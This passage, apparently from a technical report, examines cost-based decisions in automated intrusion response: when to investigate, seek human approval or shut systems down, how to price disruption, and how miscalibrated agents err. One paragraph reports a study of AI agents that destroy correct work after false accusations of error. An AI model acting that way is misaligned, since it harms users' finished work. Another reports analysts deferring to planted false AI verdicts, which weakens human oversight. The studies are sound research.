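The typical dilemma starts when the readings from a group of sensors stop changing. Either the network link that carries them has failed or the module that digitizes them has frozen, and the controller receives the same stale readings in both cases. Repairing the link takes about 40 minutes, and replacing the module takes about an hour. After the wrong repair, the plant keeps running on stale readings and may drift into a protective shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and identifies the fault correctly 97% of the time. The penalty is 0.2 points for a trace, 2 for either repair,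 and 100 for a shutdown.

The dataset contains 9,908 decision points from 1,990 simulated incidents. At each point, the simulator saved the complete state of the plant and tried each of the 4 to 35 candidate actions from that state. Each trial ran for up to three hours, with later decisions following a fixed playbook, and the simulator repeated it four times. The simulator used the same random events for every candidate, so differences in cost came from the actions rather than from luck.

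In the natural set of incidents, every sensor link has a backup channel. The stress set has more incidents in which the choice of repair decides whether the plant shuts down, and about half of its incidents have no backup channel.

#### Scoring with and without hindsight

Running each action in a simulator with the true cause in place is the obvious way to score it, and it almost guarantees that gathering evidence will rarely be the best choice. Under this scoring, gathering evidence was best in only 1.1% of decisions in the natural set and 1.3% in the stress set. If the link has failed, "repair the link" is one of the candidates and its score already reflects that it works, so tracing the link first can only add delay and expense.

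The defender doesn't know the cause, however. Mohammadi Ruzbahani therefore gave each ambiguous incident a twin, in which the same defender had taken the same actions and seen the same evidence but the other cause was at work. The simulator tried every action in both worlds, and the score weighted the two costs by the probability of each cause:

$$J_{\text{belief}}(a) = \pi\, J(a \mid \text{true cause}) + (1-\pi)\, J(a \mid \text{other cause})$$

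Here π is the probability that a defender with the same evidence should assign to the true cause. An action that is right under one cause and disastrous under the other no longer gets full credit just because the first cause turned out to be the true one.

| Gathering evidence is the best choice | Natural set | Stress set |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions, scored with the true cause known | 1.1% | 1.3% |
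| Ambiguous decisions, scored by what the defender knew | 15.5% | 23.0% |
| Ambiguous decisions with a backup channel | 15.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous decisions without a backup channel | None in this set | 33.1% |

Tracing the link accounted for nearly all of these cases. Simulated attacks can mislead in the same way. A designer who scores a defender's actions in a simulation where the intruder is known to be present will conclude that investigating wastes time.

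The figures also count against a blanket rule of checking first. Even in ambiguous decisions without a backup channel, something other than gathering evidence was best about two thirds of the time. A backup channel reduces the need for a check. Switching to it causes little disruption, can be reversed, and helps if the link has failed. If readings stay stale after the switch, the fault is probably in the module.

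#### Whether a learned rule benefits

The next question was whether a program trained on the belief-weighted scores would make better decisions. The program used boosted decision trees, which combine many small if-then trees, to predict the cost of each action and then chose the cheapest. Its regret is the cost of the action it chose minus the cost of the best one available. The table gives the average regret per decision on incidents held back from training, scored by what the defender knew:

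| Rule | Natural set | Stress set |
|---|---|---|
| Act first | 1.53 | 6.35 |
| Always wait five minutes | 1.39 | 6.50 |
| Investigate first | 1.42 | 3.40 |
| Learned from scores with the true cause known | 1.08 | 2.20 |
| Learned from belief-weighted scores | 1.06 | 1.95 |

Investigating first would be the safest choice for a designer who had to pick one fixed policy. It had about half the regret of acting first in the stress set and about the same regret as the other fixed policies in the natural set. But a rule that learned when to investigate did better, with 25% less regret than always investigating first in the natural set and 43% less in the stress set.

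Training on belief-weighted scores instead of hindsight scores cut regret by 11% in the stress set, and by 27% in ambiguous decisions without a backup. The 27% reduction remained statistically significant after correction for the 20 planned comparisons. The two kinds of training gave about the same results where a backup existed and in the natural set as a whole.

The learned rule still gathered evidence too often. Acting at once was better by at least 10 points in 75 test decisions in the stress set, and the rule gathered evidence in 47% of them. Mohammadi Ruzbahani tried making it gather evidence only when it predicted a saving of at least one point. On a separate part of the data, this cut the share of such mistakes from 37% to 25% with almost no change in average regret in the stress set, though regret rose slightly in the natural set.

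#### When the probabilities are wrong

The belief-weighted scores used exact probabilities, which the simulator could supply because it had generated the evidence. A real designer would have to estimate them. To see how much errors matter, Mohammadi Ruzbahani distorted the probabilities used in training. With ℓ₀ as the log-odds of a link failure before any evidence, and Λ as the weight of the evidence, the distorted log-odds were

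$$\ell' = \ell_0 + \delta + T\Lambda$$

Setting T to 2 counts the evidence twice, setting it to 0.5 counts half of it, and δ multiplies or divides the starting odds by about 2.7. Within this range, eight of the nine combinations in the stress set still beat training with hindsight, but only four by a statistically clear margin.

When the training scores treated the cause favoured by the evidence as certain, regret was 0.59 points higher than with hindsight training in the stress set and 0.38 points higher in the natural set. Diagnosing first and then scoring the response is a natural way to build such a system, but settling on a single diagnosis discards the doubt that would justify a check.

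This test covered errors in the training scores. The evidence used for the rule's decisions was undistorted, so the result doesn't show that a defender can act well on wrong information about the network.

The incidents are also equipment faults and process disturbances, not attacks, so nobody forges readings, hides logs or changes plans when the defender starts a trace. Mohammadi Ruzbahani expects the lesson about hindsight to apply to security incidents, but not the probabilities, because an attacker can choose what evidence to leave. The study also doesn't test the value of asking a person. Escalating to an operator took 15 minutes, carried a 4-point penalty and produced a correct diagnosis 85% of the time, but it was never the best action. The playbook that made the later decisions ignored the operator's report, so the diagnosis could not affect them.

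### Making an agent look first

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) offers some evidence from closer to intrusion response. It tested AIDA, a language-model agent system that challenges its provisional verdict before reaching a final one, on 1,247 security alerts. In 31 cases this step reversed a decision to escalate a harmless alert, and all 31 reversals were correct. AIDA also escalated 23 of the 26 attacks that all five comparison systems had missed. Escalating an alert only sends it to an analyst, so the reversals spared analysts' attention but did not prevent any loss of service.

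Part of the improvement came from better searching. The other systems got at least one empty search result in 97 to 208 of their 225 investigations of real attacks, compared with ten for AIDA. An empty result can mean that nothing happened or that the log never arrived. Antipov warns against treating a missing log as proof of safety, and a defender that makes this mistake will raise its confidence without any new evidence.

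Designers can also build the hold into the software that carries out an agent's commands. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that damage finished work after someone falsely accuses them of an error. One safeguard blocked deletions and rollbacks until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. It cut needless corrections by about 72%. A version that switched on only when the recent conversation showed signs of trouble cut them by about 74%, so the hold need not apply to every action. These tests did not include an intruder who could keep working while the agent looked for evidence.

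### What a person's confirmation adds

A person's confirmation of an alert is further evidence, but it can be wrong. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced analysts working under time pressure recognise 85% to 90% of real attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. These figures are rough, because the paper attributes them to operational data without naming a study. The AI investigator it tested caught 97.1% of 475 real attacks and rejected 73.4% of 319 false alarms, a rejection rate similar to the analysts'.

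The alert in the base-rate example had a 9% chance of being real. Based on the analysts' figures, an analyst's confirmation raises that chance to about 26%, which is still far below the 62.5% needed to justify powering off the payroll server. When most alerts are false, a person's approval is therefore a weaker guarantee than it sounds.

The calculation assumes that the analyst judges independently. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested whether an AI verdict sways people. Bono randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, and each analyst classified 25 e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's AI agent, and another worked without AI. The third got the e-mails in the agent's order, with the ones it judged suspicious first, but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

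The agent had made no mistakes on these e-mails, so Bono planted some. Each analyst's queue included one malicious e-mail with a false "safe" verdict and one harmless e-mail with a false "malicious" verdict.

| Analysts who got the e-mail wrong | Saw the AI's verdict | Worked without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious e-mail, marked safe | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless e-mail, marked malicious | 54% | 48% |

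Analysts who saw the agent's false "safe" verdict missed the attack almost three times as often. Some deference was reasonable, since Bono had told them that about 95% of "safe" verdicts were correct. False "malicious" verdicts made no clear difference, and Bono concludes that the analysts didn't accept the agent's malicious verdicts without question.

The second row applies to a defender that asks permission before disrupting something, and it is less reassuring than that conclusion. The analysts didn't defer to the AI, but they still approved 54% of its wrong accusations, because people working without AI misjudged the same e-mails nearly as often. The pay scheme may have contributed, since catching a malicious e-mail earned four times as much as clearing a harmless one. An analyst who had to answer for a disruption, such as a missed payroll, might be harder to convince. The first row applies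 to the agent's decisions to wait. If a person reviews those too, the agent's assurance that nothing is wrong may make the review much less useful.

Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, so each percentage is based on 50 to 60 judgements. Judging an e-mail is also simpler than judging an intrusion in progress.

There is some evidence that analysts use their own judgement in daily work. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a working security centre, analysts closed seven tickets as benign that the assistant's draft had called malicious. Only one was a clear AI error, in which the assistant treated a reference link about a piece of malware as evidence from the computer in question. In other cases, analysts closed the ticket because the network had already dropped the traffic, which is a sensible reason not to respond even if the traffic was hostile.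 The seven tickets include only verdicts that analysts overruled, so they don't show how many wrong verdicts analysts accepted.

### Approval in advance

Confirmation takes time, partly because responders have to find out who is allowed to decide. In its bulletin on AI-driven attack tools, dated 30 November 2026, CISA asks organisations to designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident, and to rehearse their response plans.

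Case-by-case approval requires someone to judge each incident before the defender acts. Alternatively, a system's owner can decide before any incident which actions are acceptable and under what conditions. The person on duty at night can then isolate the payroll server, for example, without calling the finance director.

Preparation mostly settles the cost model's response cost r and disruption penalty k. A test shows what stops working when the server goes offline and how long it takes to bring back. It can't show how likely a given alert is to be real, so a person or a system still has to estimate that probability, p. An organisation that preapproves an action "if an intruder is on the server" still has to judge whether one is there, and may act on a false positive.

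CISA's wording gives the authority to people. An organisation could extend it to software by preapproving an action to run automatically above a stated confidence level, but the bulletin doesn't recommend this.

The difference is largest where few people are on duty. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens praised separate FBI guidance for telling organisations to decide in advance who has the authority to act, and pointed out that a rural hospital or water utility may have nobody watching alerts overnight. Harry Thomas of Frenos described somebody at a small utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what can be disconnected without stopping the water. Testing the action beforehand would answer Thomas's question, but it wouldn't solve the lack of overnight staff.

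### When the attack is faster than the answer

The main objection to holding back is that an automated attack may be over before anyone replies. Measurements of attack speed vary widely, partly because they cover different stages of an attack. SANS, a security training organisation, cites an automated test that gained full privileges in about 60 seconds. It also reports that attackers in 2023 intrusions took 79 minutes on average to spread from the first machine, and about 7 minutes in the fastest cases. The FBI found that some recent intrusions with ARTEX, an AI-driven attack tool, went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours (Todd, *FBI ARTEX Alert*). Ankura (2026) describes an AI-assisted attack on a large cloud system that went from first access to broad compromise in roughly 72 hours.

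A defender would have time for a two-minute check in most of these cases, but not in the 60-second test. The two cases involving AI-assisted criminals, from the FBI and Ankura, are slower than the 2023 average, but they measure longer stretches of the attack. Gaining privileges also doesn't mean the intruder has finished doing damage. The value of a check depends on how much more harm the intruder does while the defender looks, and none of these sources measures that.

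Approval by a person takes longer than two minutes. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared the alternatives in a simulated company with 73 attacks over two days. In the automatic version, the system isolated the account or machine at once if a language model classified an alert as malicious with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts that the model confidently classified as benign, and a person reviewed the rest.

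| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by people per day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic version took 16 containment actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, such as an engineer's work on an outage. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 only reduced the wrongful actions to 1.3 a day, out of 14.

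Surprisingly, automation contained fewer attacks. Canale attributes the loss to real attacks that the model classified as harmless. The loss therefore came from letting the model close alerts, and a system that acted when the model was confident of an attack but left all other alerts open for people might avoid much of it. Canale didn't test that combination. The human delays came from an assumed distribution of working hours rather than measurements of real staff. The two medians also cover different sets of attacks, so the time saved on any one attack is unknown.

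A high volume of alerts can lengthen the wait for approval. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and that two thirds of security teams can't keep up. At two minutes each, 3,000 checks would take 100 hours of staff time a day. Only alerts that would lead to a disruptive action need approval, which shortens the queue greatly, but an alert about a real attack may still have to wait behind others.

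Leaving the whole decision to software may not solve the problem either. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) summarises a survey of 536 practitioners in which 63% reported significant shortcomings, including false positives, when AI detects or responds to threats.

A defender can sometimes avoid the choice by taking a mild, reversible action while it checks. In the earlier example of the fast intruder on the payroll server, a two-minute check cost 63 and powering off at once cost 58. Suppose the organisation has preapproved a temporary block on remote connections to the server, which stops the intruder and costs one unit a minute whether or not the alert is real. Blocking connections during the two-minute check, then powering off only if there is an intruder, costs 2 + 0.7 × 40 = 30.

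At one unit a minute, the block costs less than powering off immediately only if the reply arrives within 30 minutes, which is close to the median containment time with human review in Canale's simulation. If nobody is on duty until morning, the block would need an expiry time, and the organisation would have to decide beforehand what happens when it expires.

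## Whether attack damage and service disruption can be measured on one scale

The payroll examples so far count a root attack as 100 units of damage and a temporary block as one unit a minute. Comparing the two makes sense only if a unit of stolen data and a unit of lost service are equally bad, and the threshold formula doesn't guarantee that. Designers have to decide for themselves how much lost service is as bad as a given amount of stolen data. They have tried using relative scores, verbal ratings, money, and maps of which services depend on which.

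### Scores chosen to fit the decision

Lee and colleagues began with two separate scales. They scored damage relative to root access, the worst attack. For responses, they judged that removing an intruder from a server is twice as complex as having the firewall end some connections, and therefore that responding to a root attack or a break-in costs twice as much as responding to denial of service or probing. Neither scale can be used to compare the cost of a response with the damage from an attack.

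They put attack damage and response costs on one scale by deciding to ignore probing. That decision required a response cost above probing's damage cost of 2, so they chose 20, and the ratio then set the other response costs.

But any number above 2 would have met the requirement. The table shows what happens to the other decisions if the starting number changes and the ratios stay the same, with no disruption penalty and fully effective responses:

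| Cost of responding to a probe | Cost of responding to a root attack | Attacks whose damage exceeds the response cost | Threshold for a root attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Root access, break-ins, denial of service | 0.06 |
| 20 | 40 | Root access, break-ins | 0.40 |
| 30 | 60 | Root access | 0.60 |
| 60 | 120 | None | Never respond |

The alert in the base-rate example, with its 9% chance of being real, would justify a response in the first row but not in the second. Nothing in the experiment favours one row over the other. Lee and colleagues say they wanted to build detectors for whatever costs a site supplies, not to assess security. They also cite a warning from earlier work on risk analysis that attempts to quantify every factor usually give misleading results.

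Their costs therefore reflect a decision to ignore port scans and can't serve as evidence for it. The costs can still help a site treat similar cases alike. Suppose its managers say they would act on a one-in-three chance of a root intruder but not on a one-in-five chance. The cost of responding to a probe must then be between 10 and about 17, which implies a threshold for denial of service between 0.50 and 0.83. If the same managers would act on a 30% chance of denial of service, their judgements conflict and at least one has to change.

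### Scores derived from a security policy

Different people may score the same system differently, so *A Framework for Cost Sensitive Assessment of Intrusion Response Selection* (Strasburg, Stakhanova and colleagues, 2009) proposed a common procedure for setting the costs. As Ossenbühl and colleagues describe it, the site's security policy gives confidentiality, integrity and availability each a weight between 0 and 1. The site also lists its resources and their importance, along with the intrusions it knows about. Experts then rate each intrusion and each response between 0 and 1 on both its operational cost and its impact on those resources.

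The advantage is that the same assessment covers both attack and response. Suppose a company weights confidentiality at 0.9 and availability at 0.5 for its payroll server, while an online shop uses 0.4 and 0.9. If each harm's score equals its weight, a complete theft of data scores 0.9 for the company and taking the server offline scores 0.5, so the company should isolate the server to stop the theft. For the shop, the theft scores 0.4 and going offline scores 0.9, so it should stay online and look for a milder response.

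The ratings are still expert opinion, and they are fixed in advance, even though a payroll server's availability matters far more on the afternoon before the bank's deadline than on the morning after.

Ossenbühl and colleagues wanted a firmer basis for the importance of a service, so they took it from contracts. They divide the penalty a provider would owe for an outage by the highest such penalty, which gives an importance S between 0 and 1. The negative effect of a response is then

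$$A_n = \frac{F + S}{2}$$

where F is the share of the service's capability that the response removes. They score doing nothing in the same way, with the priority of the alert standing in for the capability the attack would remove.

This formula unintentionally keeps the contract penalty from affecting the choice of response, because S is the same for every response to an attack on a given service and cancels when the system compares them. In the paper's example, the attacked service has an importance of 1, and blocking the attacker's address, which scores 0.6, beats doing nothing, which scores 1.0. With an importance of 0, the scores would be 0.1 and 0.5, and blocking would win by the same margin. Multiplying F by S would let the penalty affect the choice once the system also weighs how often each response has worked.

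### Verbal ratings

Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues (2019) described Survivor, a response system for Linux that restores a compromised service to an earlier state and then removes some of its privileges so that the attacker can't do the same damage again. They assumed that most sites lack the accurate asset values and records of past intrusions that a numerical estimate needs. An administrator instead rates costs on seven levels, from "none" to "critical". The system never uses a response with a critical cost, because it would disable a core function.

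The researchers tested it on Gitea, a service for hosting program code, after ransomware had encrypted its files. They had rated six possible responses:

| Response | Cost to the service | Effectiveness | Still in the running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the system call that opens files | Very high | Very high | No, the next response works as well and costs less |
| Make all files read-only except session data | High | Very high | Yes |
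| Make the code repositories inaccessible | High | Moderate | No, the next response works as well and costs less |
| Make all repositories read-only | Moderate | Moderate | Yes |
| Make important repositories read-only | Low | Low | Yes |
| Make all files read-only | Critical | Very high | No, it would make the site unusable |

Eliminating three of the six requires no exchange rate between damage and disruption. Choosing among the rest does, so Survivor turns the words back into numbers: 0.3 for low, 0.5 for moderate, 0.8 for high and 0.9 for very high. It picks the response with the highest value of

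$$w \times \text{effectiveness} + (1 - w)(1 - \text{cost})$$

where w is the number for the risk, which combines the harm the attack could do with the detector's confidence. When the detector considered the ransomware very likely, w was 0.8, and making nearly all files read-only won by 0.76 to 0.38 over protecting only the important repositories. When it considered the ransomware very unlikely, w was 0.3, and the milder response won by 0.58 to 0.41.

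These numbers have no more evidence behind them than Lee and colleagues' scores, but the two choices don't depend on their exact values. Spacing the seven levels evenly between 0 and 1 would leave both unchanged. The choices are more sensitive to the step from confidence to risk. In Chevalier and colleagues' example table, raising the confidence from "very unlikely" to "unlikely" raises the risk of such an attack from low to moderate. At moderate risk and w = 0.5, the harsher response scores higher, 0.55 to 0.50.

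False alarms were tested only at the lowest confidence level, where users lost only the ability to change the protected repositories. A high-confidence false alarm would have stopped all changes and all new registrations.

### Money

People already use money to compare unlike things, and accountants can check some of the figures. In *A cost-sensitive approach for managing intrusion alerts in OT environments*, Howe, Morin and colleagues set dollar costs for detector errors on two industrial networks, one for 3D printing and one for electricity. They set the cost of a false alarm at $10 of an analyst's time. For a missed attack on the printers, they started from an hour of lost printing material, about $20,000, and assumed that 1% of misses lead to such a loss. They divided the resulting $200 equally among three types of attack, or about $67 each.

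That last step is hard to justify, because the cost of missing an attack doesn't depend on how many other types are on the list. It also changes decisions. If a miss costs $67, an alert is worth investigating when its chance of being real is above 10/(67 + 10), or 13%, but that threshold drops to about 5% if a miss costs $200. The alert with a 9% chance of being real is therefore worth investigating only at the higher cost.

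Training on such costs reduced the total cost by an average of 59% across eight scenarios, with a 1.25% loss in accuracy. The saving is measured in the same assumed dollars used in training, so it shows that the detector learned the costs but doesn't show that they were right. Howe and colleagues say one scenario multiplies the attack costs by ten, but the figures they list are a hundred times higher. With those figures, accuracy fell by about 10% on both networks because the detector raised many more false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

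The $10 figure also leaves out disruption, since these alerts go to a person rather than trigger an automatic response. Howe and colleagues describe a detector that raises 200 false alarms, at $20 each, to catch one attack that would have cost $10,000. The detector saves $6,000. If each false alarm also triggered an automatic response that cost $30 in lost work, the saving would be zero.

Regulators sometimes set a price that covers both attack damage and service disruption. Brazil's electricity transmission companies lose part of their regulated income when their facilities are out of service. *WOCI*, by Quincozes, Quincozes and colleagues, uses this rule to estimate the cost of a missed attack. For a company with an annual income of 12 million reais and a penalty multiplier of 150, an unplanned hour out of service costs about 208,000 reais, roughly 20 times the 10,000 reais the paper allows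 for investigating a false alarm. But if an automated defender mistakenly took the same facility offline for an hour, the company would presumably lose the same income, and the false alarm would cost about as much as the missed attack.

The penalty measures the company's loss, but its customers may lose much more when the power goes out. *Towards a quantitative approach to attack response* (Debar, 2015) includes collateral damage in an index of the return on a response, but notes that absolute figures for impact are hard to estimate.

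### How one stopped service disables others

Rating each machine separately, as in the Swedish experiments, can miss harm that spreads beyond it. Ossenbühl and colleagues describe a model from the Technical University of Vienna (2002) that traces this spread by recording which users and services depend on which others. It calculates how much of each one's capability would remain after a proposed response, then multiplies the missing share by a penalty the operator sets to get the loss. The model selects the response with the smallest loss.

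Suppose a company wants to know what it would cost to power off the server that checks everyone's passwords. The figures are invented:

| Service | Value | Capability left without the login server | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 50 | 0% | 50 |
| Mail | 30 | 50%, because some people are already signed in | 15 |
| Shared files | 20 | 20% | 16 |

The total loss is 81 out of 100. Someone rating the login server by itself might have given it a low value, since nobody uses a login server for its own sake.

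Stanley (2009), in *Intrusion detection and response for system and network attacks*, uses one graph of this kind for both attacks and responses. The method divides the system's total value among its services, then calculates the loss from either in the same way. An intruder who crashes the login server and a defender who powers it off each cause a loss of 81, so service lost to an attack can be compared with service lost to a response without any conversion.

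Measuring damage as lost service misses data theft. An intruder who copies the staff's bank details leaves every service running at full capability, so a graph of lost service shows no damage. *A service dependency model for cost-sensitive intrusion response* criticises existing cost methods for favouring availability over confidentiality and integrity.

The graph also has to be complete, because a missing link makes a harmful response look less harmful than it is. Survivor already gets a list of dependencies from the operating system and restores dependent services together, but it doesn't use the list when choosing a response.

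### What self-inflicted outages have cost

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee distributed a faulty update that mistook svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows XP, for a virus. Affected computers lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. McAfee estimated that less than half a percent of its business customers were affected, but 8,000 of the 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's medical school crashed, and some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without serious injuries.

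A much larger failure followed on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration file that crashed Windows machines running its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. The software failed while reading the file rather than reacting to a false alarm, but the case still gives an idea of what it costs when a defender disables many machines at once. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

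Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It reported $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses, less about $50 million it saved on fuel. CrowdStrike disputed its responsibility for much of this, pointing out that other airlines had recovered faster. Even with full accounts available afterwards, the two companies couldn't agree on what the faulty file had cost.

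Delta's chief executive said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and the airline's loss works out at about $12,500 a server. Losing only one server would probably have cost much less, because an airline can work around one missing server. A fixed disruption penalty per machine can't represent this difference, so an automated defender that isolates machines one by one, each at an acceptable estimated cost, can cause a total loss far above the sum of its estimates.

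### Which decisions survive a wrong estimate

Since nobody can measure the disruption penalty precisely, a site needs to know how much an error would shift the threshold. In the earlier example of the root attack on the payroll server, with a damage cost of 100, a response cost of 40, a fully effective shutdown and a disruption penalty of 60, the threshold is 0.625. Halving the penalty to 30 lowers it to 0.54, and doubling the penalty to 120 raises it to 0.73.

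| Belief in an attack | Penalty of 30 | Penalty of 60 | Penalty of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 0.50 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 0.60 | Power off | Wait | Wait |
| 0.70 | Power off | Power off | Wait |
| 0.91 | Power off | Power off | Power off |

The choice of penalty changes the decision only when the belief in an attack is between 0.54 and 0.73. A single alert from the 99% detector (0.09) and two independent ones (0.91) both fall outside that range. Within it, using the wrong penalty can still raise the expected cost considerably. If the true penalty is 120 and the site uses 60, powering off at a belief just above 0.625 has an expected cost of 85, compared with 62.5 for waiting.

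Errors in the damage cost matter more than errors in the disruption penalty. Halving the damage cost to 50 raises the threshold from 0.625 to 0.91, and doubling it to 200 lowers the threshold to 0.38. Assuming that a shutdown prevents all the damage when it really prevents half has the same effect as overstating the damage by a factor of two. A site with limited time to estimate costs should therefore spend more of it on how much damage an attack would do, and how much of that a response would prevent, than on the disruption penalty.

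Having a milder response available also makes the decision less sensitive to the disruption penalties. In the earlier example where the defender could end the suspicious session instead, ending it had the lowest expected cost for beliefs between 0.29 and 0.89. If both responses' disruption penalties are halved or doubled, ending the session remains the best choice for every belief between 0.38 and 0.85. That range includes 0.60 and 0.70, where the decision flipped before.

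Quincozes and colleagues found a similar mix of stable and unstable choices on recorded network traffic. They made 20 comparisons of methods for selecting the information a detector uses, varying the ratio of the cost of a missed attack to that of a false alarm from 1 to 100. The best method stayed the same in 13 comparisons and changed in the other seven, five times at a ratio below 6 and twice at a ratio just under 11. A site that knows its ratio is above 11 could therefore choose a method without estimating the ratio more precisely.

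### Rough numbers and the harms they hide

A defender with no cost figures must still decide whether to shut machines down, and any rule for deciding implies a trade-off between attack damage and disruption. Suppose a company powers off the payroll server only when it is 95% sure of a root intruder. With the damage and response costs above, that rule makes sense only if the disruption penalty is 1,100, which would make a needless shutdown eleven times as bad as the entire attack. If managers find that absurd, the threshold may be too high, or they may believe that a shutdown would come too late to prevent much of the damage. With a penalty of 60, a threshold of 95% is right if about 55% of the damage would happen anyway. Without numbers, it's hard to tell whether the rule rests on a belief that disruption is very harmful or a belief that shutdowns come too late, and only the belief about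 timing could be tested.

This is a good argument for writing down rough figures, but it doesn't show that one total captures everything that matters. A company can pay salaries a few days late, but nobody can take back bank details once they are copied. The harms also fall on different people. Employees may miss a rent payment because of a shutdown that protected the company's accounts, and the patients turned away in Rhode Island had no say in which antivirus product the hospital used.

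Expected cost also treats a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as equal to a certain loss of 100. An organisation that can absorb a hundred losses of 100 might not survive one of 10,000. It could allow for this by entering a higher damage cost, but that figure would then combine an estimate of damage with an attitude to risk, and someone revising it later couldn't separate the two.

Designers can limit the problem by combining harms into a single total as late as possible. They can first discard any response that disrupts service more and works no better than another, as Survivor does, and then show the harms of the remaining responses separately to whoever sets the weights. They can also forbid some actions outright. A hospital might never allow software to disconnect a machine in an operating theatre, whatever the detector reports.

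Such a ban is also a trade-off, because it treats disrupting the protected function as worse than any damage an attack could do. If an administrator rated paying salaries as a core function, Survivor would never power off the payroll server, even if an intruder were certainly on it and copying the bank details. The people who set the ban have to accept that outcome in advance, because the software will not recalculate the trade-off during the attack.

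## What happens to the decision when the agent's picture of the network is wrong

Take the payroll server with a damage cost of 100, a response cost of 40, a disruption penalty of 60 and a fully effective shutdown. The agent should power it off when the probability of an intruder is above 0.625. If the true probability is p, acting instead of waiting saves on average

$$100p - \big[40 + 60(1-p)\big] = 160p - 100$$

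The agent doesn't know p and has to act on its own estimate. Suppose an intruder is present in only half the cases where the agent reports 0.9. In those cases it expects to save 44 by shutting the server down, but on average it loses 20. An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, and this one is overconfident.

The size of an error is a poor guide to its cost. An agent that reports a probability of 0.99 when the truth is 0.70 is off by 29 points but loses nothing, because shutting down is the right action at either probability. An agent that reports 0.65 when the truth is 0.60 shuts down when it should wait, but this costs only 4. Underconfidence can be worse than overconfidence: an agent that reports 0.5 when the truth is 0.9 waits and gives up a saving of 44. A calibration score averaged over all reports is therefore a poor measure of harm, especially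 on a quiet network, where most reports are close to zero and small errors don't change the decision.

An agent that exaggerates all its evidence in the same proportion reports probabilities too close to 0 or 1, which matters most when the threshold for a shutdown is far from 0.5. With a threshold of 0.625, an agent that doubles its log-odds starts acting when the correct probability is about 0.56, so its needless shutdowns lose at most 10 each. If a shutdown prevents only half the damage, the threshold rises to 0.91, and the same agent starts acting when the correct probability is 0.76.

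### Alerts that repeat each other

Overconfidence often comes from counting the same evidence twice. In the base-rate example, the odds start at 1 to 999 and each independent alert multiplies them by 99, so one alert gives a probability of 9% and two give 91%. If the second alert only repeats the first, because both rules match the same remote command, the probability is still 9%. An agent that treats the two alerts as independent calculates 91% and shuts the server down, expecting to save 45, but on average it loses 86.

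Partial overlap is enough to cause this mistake. If the two detectors are independent, the second misfires on 1% of the harmless events that trigger the first. Suppose it misfires on a share c of them instead, while still catching 99% of attacks. The odds after both alerts are then

$$\frac{99}{999} \times \frac{0.99}{c}$$

and they correspond to a probability above 0.625 only if c is below about 6%. Two rules that share one harmless cause in every ten or twenty false alarms no longer justify a shutdown together, though each is as accurate as before.

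Repeated alerts over time have the same effect. A two-minute maintenance job could trigger an alert in each of four successive 30-second steps, and the agent would count them as four separate pieces of evidence.

An agent can also go wrong by treating machines as independent. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) makes that assumption to keep the agent's beliefs simple enough to compute. But intruders spread from one machine to the next, and one bad detection rule can flag many machines at once. Suppose each of ten machines has a 10% chance of being compromised. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised is 65%. If a single cause explains the suspicion on all ten, the chance is 10%. With the payroll server's costs, an agent that assumes independence would cut off the whole group and lose 84 on average.

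### A network that changes after training

An estimate can be right when training ends and wrong a month later. Hammar's thesis includes a test in which the meaning of the alerts changes partway through. In each step, traffic from an address triggers no alert, a medium-priority alert or a high-priority one:

| Alert | Client, before | Attacker, before | Client, after | Attacker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
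| None | 85% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Medium priority | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| High priority | 5% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

Before the change, a medium-priority alert is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from a client. Afterwards that ratio is reversed, so the alert becomes evidence that an address belongs to a client. If an address starts with a 30% chance of belonging to an attacker, then after two medium-priority alerts an agent still using the old figures calculates a 79% chance, while the true chance is under 5%. If the payroll server's costs applied to that address, the agent would lose 93 on average by blocking it.

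The table also shows that clients after the change produce exactly the same mix of alerts as the attacker did before it. An agent with the old model will therefore grow more certain that an ordinary client is an attacker the longer it watches. Starting from a probability of 1%, it passes the 0.625 threshold after about nine observations on average.

Much smaller changes occur every day. Hammar also varied the number of clients on the network, which rises and falls with the time of day and affects the number of alerts. The defender's cost increased as its estimate of the number of clients became less accurate. On the Swedish test network, there was a mismatch from the start because Nyberg and colleagues trained their more cautious agent with fewer false reports than the live system produced.

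### Blind spots and silenced sensors

A network model can leave out a machine. The intruder on the Swedish network always kept a foothold on a computer that nobody monitored. If an agent's list of possible states doesn't include "intruder on that computer", the agent gives that state a probability of zero, and under Bayes' theorem no evidence can raise it. The agent might clean the payroll server, see the intruder return and clean it again, each time expecting to prevent all the damage. It then has the wrong value for the residual damage ε as well as for p, because a shutdown prevents much less damage when the intruder can come back.

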